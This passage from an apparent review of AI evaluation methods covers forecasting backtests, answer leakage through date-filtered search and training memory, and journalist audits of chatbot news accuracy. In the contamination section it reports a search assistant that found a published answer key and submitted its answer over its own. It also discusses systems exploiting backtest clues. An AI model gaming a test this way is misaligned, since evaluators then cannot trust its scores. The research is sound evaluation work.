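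That decline helps show how quickly a model becomes outdated. It doesn't isolate forecasting ability, though, because a model may remember some of the older events. A tester could get fresh questions whose answers no model can have memorized by finding scheduled events, such as votes and court dates, in news reports and asking about them before they take place.

### When the outcome is unclear

Someone writing an ordinary news question can word it to fit the reported event, but someone writing a forecasting question has to anticipate what might happen. Suppose the question is "Will Port Ellery's council vote by 31 December 2026 to close the ferry?" and the council votes to suspend the service until March. A resident may think the ferry has closed, while the council may insist it hasn't. The writer could have avoided this ambiguity by defining "close" as ending the service for at least six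 months, but only by thinking of a temporary suspension in advance.

Real questions can also be hard to grade. "By 2030" in the Mars question could mean before the year begins or before it ends. Another ForecastBench question asked whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 casualties among uniformed personnel, but two governments at war may publish very different counts. Using language models to write questions may make the problem worse. In trials at Good Judgment, the models relied on data that did not exist and wrote ambiguous rules for deciding the outcome.

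Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring 2026 tournament, or about 9%. These included one of the 100 questions for the Pros, which an ambiguity made impossible to answer clearly. Annulling a question is usually better than guessing, but it can bias the test. Questions are more likely to become unanswerable when something unexpected happens, so the remaining questions may be those where events went as expected. Testers should publish the annulled questions with the forecasts, so that others can check whether any reasonable resolution would change the ranking.

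ForecastBench resolves its questions automatically. For market questions, it copies the resolution from the site the question came from, including any mistakes, and for dataset questions, it uses the latest figure. There seems to be no published estimate of how often these automatic resolutions are wrong.

Even a low error rate would matter. If a system gives a 90% chance to an event that happens, its Brier score is 0.01. If the program wrongly records that the event did not happen, the score is 0.81. If the program made this error on a random 2% of such questions, the system's average score would rise by 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.016, nearly as much as the gap of 0.017 between the superforecasters and the best AI systems in March 2026. The average for a more cautious system that gave these events a 70% chance would rise by only 0.008. Random errors therefore make the gap between confident, accurate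 forecasters and cautious ones look smaller than it is.

The logarithmic score that Metaculus uses is even more sensitive to wrong resolutions. Suppose the bots give an event a 99% chance, the Pros give it 90%, and it happens. The bots gain about 10 points on that question. If someone resolves it the wrong way, the bots lose 230 points instead. Over 99 questions, this mistake would lower their average by about 2.4 points, almost twice the Pros' lead in the spring.

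Testers could measure the error rate by having two people use the original sources to resolve a random sample of questions, without seeing the automatic result. If they found 4 errors in 200 questions, the estimate would be 2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.5% to 5%. That interval is too wide to rank systems with similar scores, so testers should also check by hand every question on which a leading system was confident and apparently wrong. They should check an equal number on which those systems were confident and apparently right, to avoid correcting only the errors that lowered the leaders' scores.

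## How answers leak into a test

Whether finding an answer counts as a leak depends on what the test measures. Suzgun and colleagues asked assistants about the day's BBC news, so the assistants were supposed to find that morning's article. In a backtest, the assistant should forecast the event as if it had not yet happened, so finding the article is a fault. Copying from the test's own answer key is a fault in both kinds of test.

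Testers can rarely rule out every leak. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, therefore recommends that each study list the ways answers could still have reached the system.

### Search with a date filter

Most backtests let the forecaster search the web, with a date filter that should exclude anything published after the forecast date. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (February 2026), El Lahib, Xia and colleagues checked how well such filters work. They took 393 settled questions from Metaculus and collected about 100 pages for each from Google, with the filter set to the day the question opened. They did the same on DuckDuckGo for 389 of the questions. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, scored every page from 0 (no later information relevant to the question) to 4 (gives the answer).

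| Questions with at least one page containing | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| A weak hint or more from after the filter date | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| Major later information | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| The answer itself | 41.0% | 54.8% |

About a third of all the pages contained some later information. On Google the share was 46% for questions from 2021 and 27% for those from 2025, probably because older pages had more time to change.

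These figures describe the worst page out of about 100, so a forecaster that reads ten pages will see fewer leaks. The 41% and 55% may also be too high because false alarms add up over 100 pages. If the model wrongly marked one page in 200 as giving the answer, about 39% of questions would have at least one false alarm (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). Two people checked 134 pages and mostly agreed with the model, but their sample included at least 19 pages at every score, so it doesn't show how often the model wrongly marks ordinary pages.

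Many of the leaks are real, though, as shown by how much they improved forecasts. The model gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after its training cutoff, using different groups of pages found through Google. Each question had at least one page marked as giving the answer.

| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 |
| No later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
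| Major later information or the answer | 4.8 | 0.108 |
| The answer only | 2.6 | 0.129 |

The leaky pages cut the Brier score from 0.242 to 0.108 (lower is better), while the clean pages hardly helped. In an ordinary backtest, search would have seemed to help this model greatly, even though nearly all of the benefit came from leaks.

The effect on a whole test would be smaller, because the researchers chose questions with a leaked answer. If 41% of questions improved by 0.134 and the rest did not, the average would improve by about 0.055. That is still three times the gap between the superforecasters and the best AI systems on ForecastBench in March 2026. The leaks might also matter less in practice, when a forecaster finds them among dozens of pages that don't reveal the answer.

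El Lahib and colleagues identified four causes:

- Publishers update old pages. One question, opened in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024. Google returned a missile database that dated from 2017 but listed launches up to 2023.
- Boxes of related stories show current headlines. For the same question, Google returned a 2016 article with a box that mentioned a launch in December 2023.
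- An absence can be telling. For "Will there be a US-Iran war by 2024?", Google returned a CNN timeline of the conflict from 1951 to 2025 with no war in it.
- Pages carry wrong dates. One page gave 2020 as the year of its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023, which answered a question from 2021. Checking the date printed on the page would not have caught this.

Search results can leak answers even when no page contains later information, because today's search engine ranks the old pages. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018. The Wuhan Institute of Virology appeared prominently, although it became world-famous only during the Covid-19 pandemic. The researchers can't prove that later events caused this ranking, but a forecaster who saw those results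 in a backtest might guess that the institute would soon become important. El Lahib and colleagues scored each page separately, so their audit would have missed this kind of leak.

Telling the model to ignore later events doesn't solve the problem either. *TEMPO* (2026) includes a test in which models ranked stocks as of a past date. One model, Qwen3-30B, had a leakage rate of 5.4% when told to ignore later events, and 9.8% with date-filtered search, because the filter let through financial news about later events.

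### Questions that give away their answers

A backtest can leak answers even when the assistant can't search, because testers choose the questions after they know what happened. Paleka and colleagues compare this to a time traveller from 2035 who asks you whether humans will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller can already grade your answer, the right answer must be "yes", because nobody could confirm a "no" until 2040.

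The question "Will Port Ellery's council vote by 31 December 2026 to close the ferry?" has the same problem. Suppose someone runs a backtest on 5 December and includes only settled questions. If the council had not yet voted for closure, the question would still be open and left out of the test. An assistant that has the test date can therefore answer "yes" without any information about the ferry.

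Sometimes a question's inclusion in a test reveals that the answer is "no." In 2021, a forecaster could reasonably have asked, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a backtest run in 2025 could include this question only because her death had already settled the answer.

Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set and 10% in another had this flaw. If such questions made up 10% of a test, a system that spotted the pattern, and would otherwise have answered 50% on them, would improve its Brier score by 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. Testers can avoid this by including a question only when every possible answer could have been confirmed by the day of the test, which would mean holding the ferry question until January.

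Writing questions from old news reports causes a different bias. Reporters mostly cover things that happened, and a question based on their reports can be so specific that nobody would have asked it beforehand. One question in Daily Oracle, the set made from daily news, was whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of Daily Oracle's questions are too specific, although they acknowledge that the judgement is subjective.

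Daily Oracle includes slightly altered questions with the opposite outcome to balance its question set, but simple text classifiers still got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right by using shortcuts in the wording. Testers can run the same check on their own questions. If a simple program that knows nothing about the news does much better than chance, the wording is giving answers away.

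Paleka and colleagues have no proof that forecasting systems used these clues, or that the clues inflated published scores. If all systems benefited equally, their ranking would not change. But a system that detects it is in a backtest has more opportunity to use the clues than one that treats the date in its instructions as the real date.

### When an assistant finds the answer key

Once testers publish their questions and answers, an assistant with search can find them. For *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues recorded every page that three of Perplexity's search assistants retrieved while taking three well-known fixed tests. One was Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions written by experts. On about 3.4% of those questions, the assistants retrieved a copy of the test from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. In one case, an assistant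 worked out an answer, compared it with the one in the copy and submitted the copy's answer instead.

When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, these leaks added only about half a point to the overall score. The researchers also tested assistants from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a page from Hugging Face, perhaps because their tools could not read the site's previews.

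Older tests leak much more. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used six medical tests, some taken from exams that students discuss and copy online. The assistant Tongyi DeepResearch found a page with both the question and the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions in one of these tests, MedMCQA, from 2022. Its provisional answers were right 19% of the time just before it found such a page and 79% of the time just afterwards. Finding a page with the question but no answer did not reliably help.

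They also gave 100 questions from another test, MedQA, to three other assistants:

| Assistant | Found a page with question and answer | Correct with search | Correct without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 60% | 99% | 97% |
| Step Deep Research | 9% | 93% | 92% |
| Valyu Deep Research | 0% | 87% | not tested |

Gemini opened pages with the answers to 60 questions, but search raised its score by only two points because it could already answer nearly all of them without search. The number of leaks therefore doesn't show how much they raised the score. Valyu had no leaks, probably because it searches selected sources such as PubMed, a database of medical research, but on a test made from PubMed articles its leakage rate was 78%.

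The best way to measure how much leaked answers raise a score is to block the leaked pages and ask the questions again. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a fixed test that requires difficult web searches. Its checks flagged 11 answers that the model had reached in an unintended way. With the leaks blocked, the model still got 8 of the 11 right, and Anthropic corrected the score from 86.81% to 86.57%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 5 of 11 flagged answers were still right, and the score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. Marking every flagged answer wrong would have made both scores too low.

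Rolling news tests can leak in the same way. LiveNewsBench's current questions are public, and Zhang and colleagues release its older ones as training material for search models, so an old release can't be used as a clean test.

Finding a published test question can give an assistant an unfair advantage even when the underlying facts are already in the news. Some LiveNewsBench questions require arithmetic on figures from several articles. The result is unlikely to appear in any news report, but it is in the published dataset. An assistant that finds the dataset can copy the answer without searching for the figures or doing the arithmetic, which are what the test is supposed to measure. To detect this, testers can check whether the assistant opened any of the project's own files.

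Published answers can also end up in the training text of later models, but a good score without search doesn't prove this happened. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that one model, MiniMax M2.5, answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions without search when given four attempts. On new questions that depended on facts from the previous 90 days, every model scored below 2%. The paper attributes the difference partly to general knowledge, since a model can know the facts behind a question without having seen the test.

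### Measuring leaks through memory

In a backtest, a model may also have learned the outcome during training. Testers often check for this by comparing its scores on events before and after its training cutoff. Much higher scores on the earlier events are a sign that it learned their outcomes in training.

Zhang and Stadie showed in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (August 2026) that this check doesn't work. They scored five leading models on ForecastBench questions that were settled at least 30 days after each model's stated cutoff. If those dates were right, none of the outcomes could have been in the models' training data. Yet four of the five did significantly better on the older half of their questions, with gaps of up to 0.061 in their Brier scores relative to the crowd. A model has more information about the months around its cutoff than about later ones, so its forecasts get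 worse as that information ages, and this decline looks just like leakage.

Asking more questions can't solve this problem. Zhang and Stadie prove that if a model's measured Brier score before its cutoff is 0.15, the scores alone are consistent with any amount of leakage from 0 to 0.85, so the tester needs a comparison from outside the backtest.

They also show which questions leakage affects most. Suppose a model's honest forecast would be *h* and the outcome is *o*, but partial memory of the event moves the forecast a share *w* of the way from *h* to *o*. The remaining error is (1 − *w*) times the honest error, so the squared error falls by

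(*h* − *o*)² × *w*(2 − *w*)

If a model with no memory of the outcome would forecast 40% and the event happens, its squared error is 0.36. If a partial memory moves the forecast halfway towards the outcome, to 70%, the error falls to 0.09, which is three-quarters of the improvement that a full memory would give. If the model would forecast 90% without any memory, its squared error is only 0.01, so leakage can hardly improve it. A few remembered surprises can therefore distort a test score more than many remembered but predictable outcomes.

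Zhang and Stadie estimate total leakage with two kinds of comparison. In one, they check whether a model's error jumps at its training cutoff. The model's general knowledge should fade gradually as events get newer, but its memory of outcomes should stop at the cutoff, so a jump there suggests leakage.

The other method compares the tested model with a second model that has no memory of any of the events but becomes outdated in the same way. Suppose the tested model's Brier score rises from 0.150 before its cutoff to 0.210 after it, and the second model's rises from 0.170 to 0.215 on the same questions. The second model's increase of 0.045 is due to ageing, so the remaining 0.015 of the tested model's 0.060 increase is the estimated leakage. The tested model's adjusted score for the earlier period is 0.150 + 0.015 = 0.165.

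Zhang and Stadie tested their methods by creating leaks on purpose. They trained two copies of a Qwen model on text that included news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. The text was the same for both, except that only one copy's documents included the outcomes. Each question had 0 to 64 documents. A single document with the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 improved it by 0.063. With none, there was no significant difference. Scores improved most on the hardest questions, as the formula predicts, but by less than predicted.

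The experiment also showed that a jump can overstate how much leaked answers help. The jump at the artificial cutoff was 0.052, about twice the average improvement of 0.024 on the questions with leaked answers. Most of the leaked outcomes were "no", so the model had learned to lean towards "no", which made its forecasts of later events worse. Adding the whole jump to a score would therefore have overcorrected it.

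Five real models showed a gap between results before and after a chosen date, but none showed significant leakage once Zhang and Stadie compared it with a well-matched model. But when they compared one model with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo instead, the leakage estimate rose to 0.055, probably because GPT-3.5 Turbo was too weak to benefit from recent knowledge in the same way.

They found one suspicious jump, of 0.078, at GPT-5.5's cutoff in December 2025. They compared GPT-5.5 with two earlier OpenAI models whose forecasts were made before the events, so those forecasts can't contain leaks. But only 60 questions came from before the cutoff, and a comparison with other companies' models gave a jump of 0.034, which was not significant. The result is a reason to suspect a leak, but it doesn't justify subtracting 0.078 from GPT-5.5's apparent advantage.

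The findings of no leakage are also weak evidence, because the five comparisons could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 to 0.10, several times larger than the gaps between leading forecasters. An adjusted score is better than an unadjusted one if the comparison model is well matched, but adjusted backtests still can't rank systems with similar scores.

### Filtering the live web

Forecasters can search the live web in a backtest if a filter removes the leaks first. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes a system in which a language model blocks pages that contain later information or reveal the answer. The forecaster can still search more freely than it could in a fixed collection of pages.

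Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, measured how well a similar defence works. It has four layers:

1. The Brave search engine returns only pages dated before the forecast.
2. Gemini 3 Flash reads the results and removes any that contain later information.
3. Data tools return only figures for dates before the forecast.
4. The program blocks web addresses that might show the outcome, such as the question's own page on a betting site.

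Another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, then checked 2,272 search results that had passed the date filter and judged that 341 of them (15%) contained leaks. Gemini had removed 320 of these. The rest made up only 1.5% of the results that reached the forecaster, but because each question draws on many results, they affected 14 of the 76 questions that used web search (18.4%).

Gemini also removed 30% of the clean results. It rejected one page for mentioning the weather in Dijon in June 2025, although the page only described a typical June. A strict filter can therefore make a forecaster look worse than it is. It can also make one look better, because it removes the whole of any page that has since been updated, including older text that might have pointed to the wrong outcome. Both sets of verdicts come from language models, so the true leakage rate could be higher or lower than 1.5%.

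Murphy acknowledges that the third layer does not catch figures that a source has revised since the forecast date. For example, a tool that checks only which month a figure describes would now return a loss of American jobs for June 2025, but a forecaster in July 2025 would have seen a gain. Backtests need the figures as they stood on the forecast date.

### Freezing the web

A safer method is to search only pages saved before the forecast date. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) uses an archive with 20.1 million captures of news pages and 684 Wikipedia articles, all from before 1 July 2026. Each copy was already public by then, so nobody has to check it for later information. The archive's search program ranks pages mainly by matching words, using word counts from the archive alone, so later events can't affect the order. Another frozen collection, BTF-2, still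 uses live Google results to order its pages, so it is vulnerable to the kind of leak in the Wuhan example.

*FutureSim* (2026) found faults in the date filter of a live search service, so it uses 7.36 million articles from 141 news sources. It also turns off web search and lets the forecaster open only articles published up to the simulated date.

A frozen archive contains only what someone saved. The 20.1 million captures are all in English, so a system that searches Hindi news well would get no credit. A forecaster may also do worse than in real life because its usual search engine is better than the archive's.

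*ForecastGym* (Tao and Li, 2026) avoids this second problem by recording results from real search engines. Every two days, it saves what four commercial search services return for questions that are still open, then replays those results in their original order once the outcomes are known. The first release has 150 questions and about 131,000 search results. Changing the search service altered a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst models. Without a shared record of results, a comparison of forecasting systems may therefore mostly reflect which search service each one uses.

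The drawback is that the test measures how well a model uses evidence but not how well it looks for it, because every model gets results from searches that Tao and Li chose in advance.

Freezing the web also doesn't stop answers from leaking through a model's memory or badly chosen questions. Testers still need to use events from after the model's training and choose questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the test date.

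### Keeping questions private or using them once

Keeping the questions private prevents assistants from finding the answer key, at least for a while. Wang and colleagues recommend restricting access to test questions and banning people from sharing them. These rules are hard to enforce because, as Han and colleagues point out, anyone who gets access to a restricted dataset on Hugging Face can upload an open copy. Testing a commercial assistant also sends the questions to the company that runs it, and the assistant may pass parts of them to a search engine.

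Keeping the answer key private also stops outsiders from checking it. Without access to the key, they could not have found faults such as the rounded border length or the duplicated options in the BBC questions. Testers can share the key with a few independent reviewers during the test and publish it afterwards.

News tests have an easier option, which is to use each question only once. The testers write the questions in the morning, put them to every assistant at the same time, and publish them only after saving all the replies. No assistant can find an answer key that is not yet online, and later leaks can't change replies already saved. Writing new questions for each test would be expensive for a test like Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions took experts a long time to write, but an OKBench set costs about four dollars.

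Using each question only once also works for forecasts, if testers ask before the outcome is known. They then have to wait for the outcome before they can score the answers, so backtests, which ask about past events, remain useful while developers are still trying out changes. Paleka and colleagues recommend a live test for claims about how well a finished system forecasts.

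## Audits by journalists and fact-checkers

In a live audit, journalists or fact-checkers read every reply in full. This takes much longer than comparing a short answer with an answer key, so audits often use only a few dozen questions. Audits also count more kinds of fault than automated tests do, and the problem rates they report can be several times as high as the error rates from those tests.

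### How an audit runs

Auditors first choose the questions. They can use questions that audiences ask, as the broadcasters did for the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), or base them on known falsehoods, as NPR and NewsGuard did. They then type each question into the public app or website and save the reply with its links and the time. Some larger audits send the questions through the companies' programming interfaces instead, which is faster but may bypass instructions and safeguards in the public product.

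Raters then judge each reply against written criteria. NPR's raters, as Huo describes, answered three yes-or-no questions about each one:

1. Does it begin with a direct and accurate answer, or by challenging the false premise?
2. Does it accurately analyse the premise or its sources at any point?
3. Does it end with the correct conclusion?

Three yeses made the reply a "debunk" and three noes a "complete fail". Anything in between was "muddled".

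Raters disagree even when they have written criteria. Suppose an assistant correctly reports that Port Ellery's council voted to close the ferry but leaves out that the boats will run until March. One journalist may call this a significant lack of context and another a minor one. To handle this, two people usually rate the reply separately, then settle their differences by discussion or by asking a third person. They should also publish how often they disagreed at first, because the final ratings don't show it.

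The EBU and BBC's raters found at least some issue in 81% of replies, with a significant issue in 45% and only lesser issues in 36%. Raters who drew the line between minor and significant slightly more strictly could have pushed the 45% figure well above half.

### The EBU and BBC study

In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 core questions in 14 languages to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Broadcasters could add their own questions about local and national issues, which brought the total to 3,113. The main results come from 2,709 replies to the core questions.

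Journalists at each broadcaster rated the replies on five criteria: accuracy (including that of quotations), sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, context, and editorialization (adding a point of view that the cited source doesn't contain). Significant issues were most common in sourcing, affecting 31% of replies, followed by accuracy at 20% and context at 14%.

These are the percentages of replies with significant issues:

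| Assistant | Any criterion | Sourcing |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30 | 15 |
| ChatGPT | 36 | 24 |
| Copilot | 37 | 15 |
| Gemini | 76 | 72 |
| All four | 45 | 31 |

Gemini accounts for much of the headline figure, which would be about 34% without it. But the rate of accuracy problems was between 18% and 22% for all four assistants, so Gemini came last because of its sourcing. A user who cared only about the facts would have had little reason to prefer one of the others.

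A reply counts towards the 45% if it fails any of the five criteria. If failures on sourcing, accuracy and context were independent, 1 − (0.69 × 0.80 × 0.86), or about 53%, of replies would have at least one. The actual share is lower even with two more criteria included, so the problems tended to occur in the same replies. Adding criteria can raise this rate but cannot lower it. For example, an assistant with a 5% chance of failing each of ten independent criteria would have a problem in about 40% of its replies.

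Many of the factual errors were out-of-date answers. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis in at least one reply when asked who the pope was, weeks after his death and the election of Leo XIV. Copilot did so in a reply that also gave the date Francis died. Copilot's answer to a BBC question about bird flu described a vaccine trial in Oxford as under way, based on a BBC article from 2006.

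The journalists also caught faults that a test with short answers would miss. Of the 1,053 replies with direct quotations, 12% had significant issues with those quotations. When the BBC asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" and kept the quotation marks. It seems to have made up two other quotations in the same reply.

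The choice of questions made a large difference. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of replies to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, compared with 9% for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The six questions with the highest rates averaged 44%, and the six with the lowest averaged 15%. With the same assistants and raters, an audit using only questions like the first six would therefore have found about three times as many problems as one using only questions like the last six.

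The wording of the questions may also have raised the rate. Each question began with an instruction such as "Use BBC News sources where possible", which few ordinary users would type. When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked about the pope, ChatGPT supported one of its answers with a link to the Wikipedia page on Yle. Gemini, told to use Radio France, answered a serious question about Elon Musk with jokes from a satirical Radio France programme. The instruction probably contributed to both bad replies. Asking the same questions without it would show how much it affected the rate.

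The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), overstates the study's findings. Its full headline puts the rate of misrepresentation at 45%, but that figure includes replies whose only significant fault was a missing link. Such replies are harder to check, but they don't necessarily misrepresent anything.

### The BBC's two rounds

The BBC had already run a smaller audit of the same four assistants. It collected the replies in December 2024 and published the results in February 2025. To see whether the assistants had improved, the EBU and BBC compared that round with the BBC's own share of the later study:

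| Replies with significant issues | December 2024 | May–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any criterion | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Context | 22% | 13% |
| Opinion versus fact | 12% | 3% |
| *Replies rated* | *362* | *237* |

The fall from 51% to 37% is too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error on that difference would be about 8 points if the replies were independent. For accuracy, the difference is 6 points and the margin is about 7, so the evidence that the assistants became more accurate is weak. Some of the overall improvement came from better linking. In the first round, 25 replies gave no direct link to a source, compared with one in the second.

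The BBC also switched from paid or business versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in 2024 to free ones in 2025. If paid versions are better, the table understates the progress. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o both times and showed no improvement in accuracy, while Gemini's rate of significant accuracy problems fell from 46% to 25%.

The EBU said in October 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Advanced Television's 2026 article on the EBU's campaign for AI rules still used the October 2025 figures. Those figures describe products from mid-2025, such as ChatGPT running on GPT-4o and Gemini running on 2.5 Flash, so they don't measure the error rate of today's assistants.

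### Asking the same question every day

An audit that asks each question once can't tell a lasting fault from a bad day. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, addressed this in 2026 by asking leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers 22 questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Fact-checkers rated the replies by hand on five criteria:

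- factuality
- transparency, including whether the chatbot admits uncertainty and cites good sources
- timeliness
- consistency, both over time and between different wordings of a question
- civic responsibility, which covers balance and not amplifying misinformation.

The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the main falsehoods behind the sensitive civic questions. But some presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or a figure. Several gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. In a few cases the answers were plainly inconsistent, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

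An assistant's answer can change from wrong to right overnight, as in the report's title, for several reasons. The assistant may have searched the web on Monday but not on Sunday, which is probably also why ChatGPT changed its answer about Nicolás Maduro's capture. A web page may have changed, the company may have updated the model, or the assistant's answers may vary from one attempt to the next. Asking the same question several times on the same day would help separate these causes. If the answers vary as much within a day as between days, random variation is enough to explain the change.

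Two assistants can have the same average accuracy but be unreliable in different ways. Suppose assistant X always gets the same 20 of the 22 questions right and the other two wrong, while assistant Y gets each question right on ten days out of eleven, with the bad days falling at random. Both average 91%, so an audit that asks each question once gives them the same expected score. Asking again the next day will usually correct an error from Y but never one from X.

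Daily repetition adds less evidence about accuracy in general than the number of replies suggests. Over 70 days, 22 questions produce 1,540 replies from each chatbot, but replies to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. If the correlation between them is ρ, the replies are worth about as much as

1,540 / (1 + 69ρ)

replies to separate questions. With a ρ of 0.5, that is about 43. For assistant X, whose answers never change, ρ is 1 and the 1,540 replies are worth only 22. The design is therefore good for measuring consistency and poor for estimating how often a chatbot is right about the news as a whole.

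Full Fact's question set also leaves out some of the falsehoods that chatbots handle worst. In a separate analysis in August, Full Fact (2026) asked about fake content and false claims circulating online, and several models gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact had written about the claims. Publishing a correction therefore doesn't guarantee that an assistant will find or use it.

### Questions built on propaganda

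The NPR and NewsGuard test used 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. NewsGuard supplied the stories and its own fact-checks. For each story, the researchers wrote one neutral question, in the style of "Did this happen?", and one that assumed the story was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, outlets aligned with the Kremlin blamed Ukraine, so the researchers asked the chatbots why Ukraine had bombed it. All the chatbots rejected that premise.

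In mid-July 2026 NewsGuard entered the 30 questions by hand into ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with access to the web. On average the chatbots debunked the falsehood about three-quarters of the time. With 30 questions for each chatbot, a score of 75% has a margin of error of about 15 points, or slightly more because the questions come in pairs. The test gives a fair idea of how the chatbots did as a group but is too small to show which was best.

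Huo also compared the chatbots with ordinary search results, using a looser standard. A search engine failed only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. A chatbot failed only if it did not challenge the falsehood at all. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, which is a strong result because a search engine could pass while leaving the user to pick out one good link from among the bad ones.

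The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links did, though the products varied widely. Google's summaries debunked most of the false stories, while Bing's mostly did not. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its rate is based on very few replies.

The "muddled" category includes some replies that a lenient rater might have passed. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. In the sixth paragraph, it added that it had found no official confirmation. NPR's raters did not count this as a success, and they were probably right, because anyone who read only the first few lines would have been misinformed.

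Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the replies NPR had marked as failures gave useful context and links. It also said it had already updated some of them. The queries that NPR showed Microsoft no longer produce a summary. These changes help anyone who types the same words, but they make the 30 questions useless for a repeat test, since a better score could mean only that the companies had fixed the answers to those questions. A repeat audit needs new questions for the same reason that an automated news test does.

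NewsGuard runs similar audits on its own. In Lin and Blachez (2026), *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, ten Western chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 24% of the time, close to NPR's result, and seven Chinese ones failed 53% of the time. Most of that gap arose because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer, which NewsGuard counts as a failure. Declining to answer leaves a falsehood uncorrected but doesn't repeat it, so the combined rate makes the Chinese chatbots look more deceptive than they were.

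The language of the question also matters. In Lin and Blachez (2026), *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, 11 AI tools repeated ten pro-China falsehoods 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. If each tool answered once per falsehood, the gap is about ten replies out of 110, which is small enough to be partly luck. But NewsGuard's explanation is that the tools draw on different sources in each language, which resembles what Suzgun and colleagues found for Hindi.

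### Voting information before the 2026 midterms

People also ask AI assistants about ordinary election matters such as registration deadlines, and a wrong answer can keep someone from voting. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) announced the second interim results of a study of the American midterm elections. Gardner's organization, Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), commissioned the study, and the consultancy Dewey Square Group carried it out. By 26 October 2026, it covered 151,872 answers about 63 closely fought races, from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's two AI search features.

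NPR reported on the study on 2 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's story, 13.9% of the October answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9% of answers, fewer than half of the faulty ones, the error could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day.

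Error rates varied widely around the average. Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If all seven products answered the same number of questions, the other four must have averaged about 7%.

Anthropic objected that the researchers had collected some of their data through its programming interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's answers from the interface with those from the website and found them comparable, but the comparison was internal, so outsiders can't judge it. The objection could have only a limited effect on the overall figure. Without Claude, the rate for the other six assistants would be about 11%, assuming each was asked the same number of questions.

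OpenAI objected to a different test, in which NPR used three invented voters to try to get five chatbots to recommend candidates in New York. All five declined at first. After two or three prompts, including claims that the user was in a hurry, every chatbot except Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative voter. OpenAI said that an experiment meant to draw out a particular response does not show how most voters use ChatGPT. The objection is reasonable for the candidate lists, but it does not explain wrong answers to plain questions about deadlines.

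A study this large also can't rely on journalists to read every answer. At two minutes each, 151,872 answers would take more than 5,000 hours to read, not counting the time to check 1.57 million citations. The researchers almost certainly used samples or automated grading, so the 13.9% may include some of the grading errors that affect automated tests.

Other election audits reached different rates because they measured different things. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI in which 90% of chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% of the answers contained a factual error, so most had none despite the high overall failure rate. The States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections*, which examined ChatGPT and Google AI before the midterms, found that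 accuracy was improving but answers were still incomplete and inconsistent.

### How 45% and 95% can both be right

In the automated test on BBC news described earlier, the best assistants got about 95% of the questions right. The EBU and BBC found significant problems in 45% of replies. The two studies differ in almost every respect:

| | EBU and BBC audit | Automated test by Suzgun and colleagues |
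|---|---|---|
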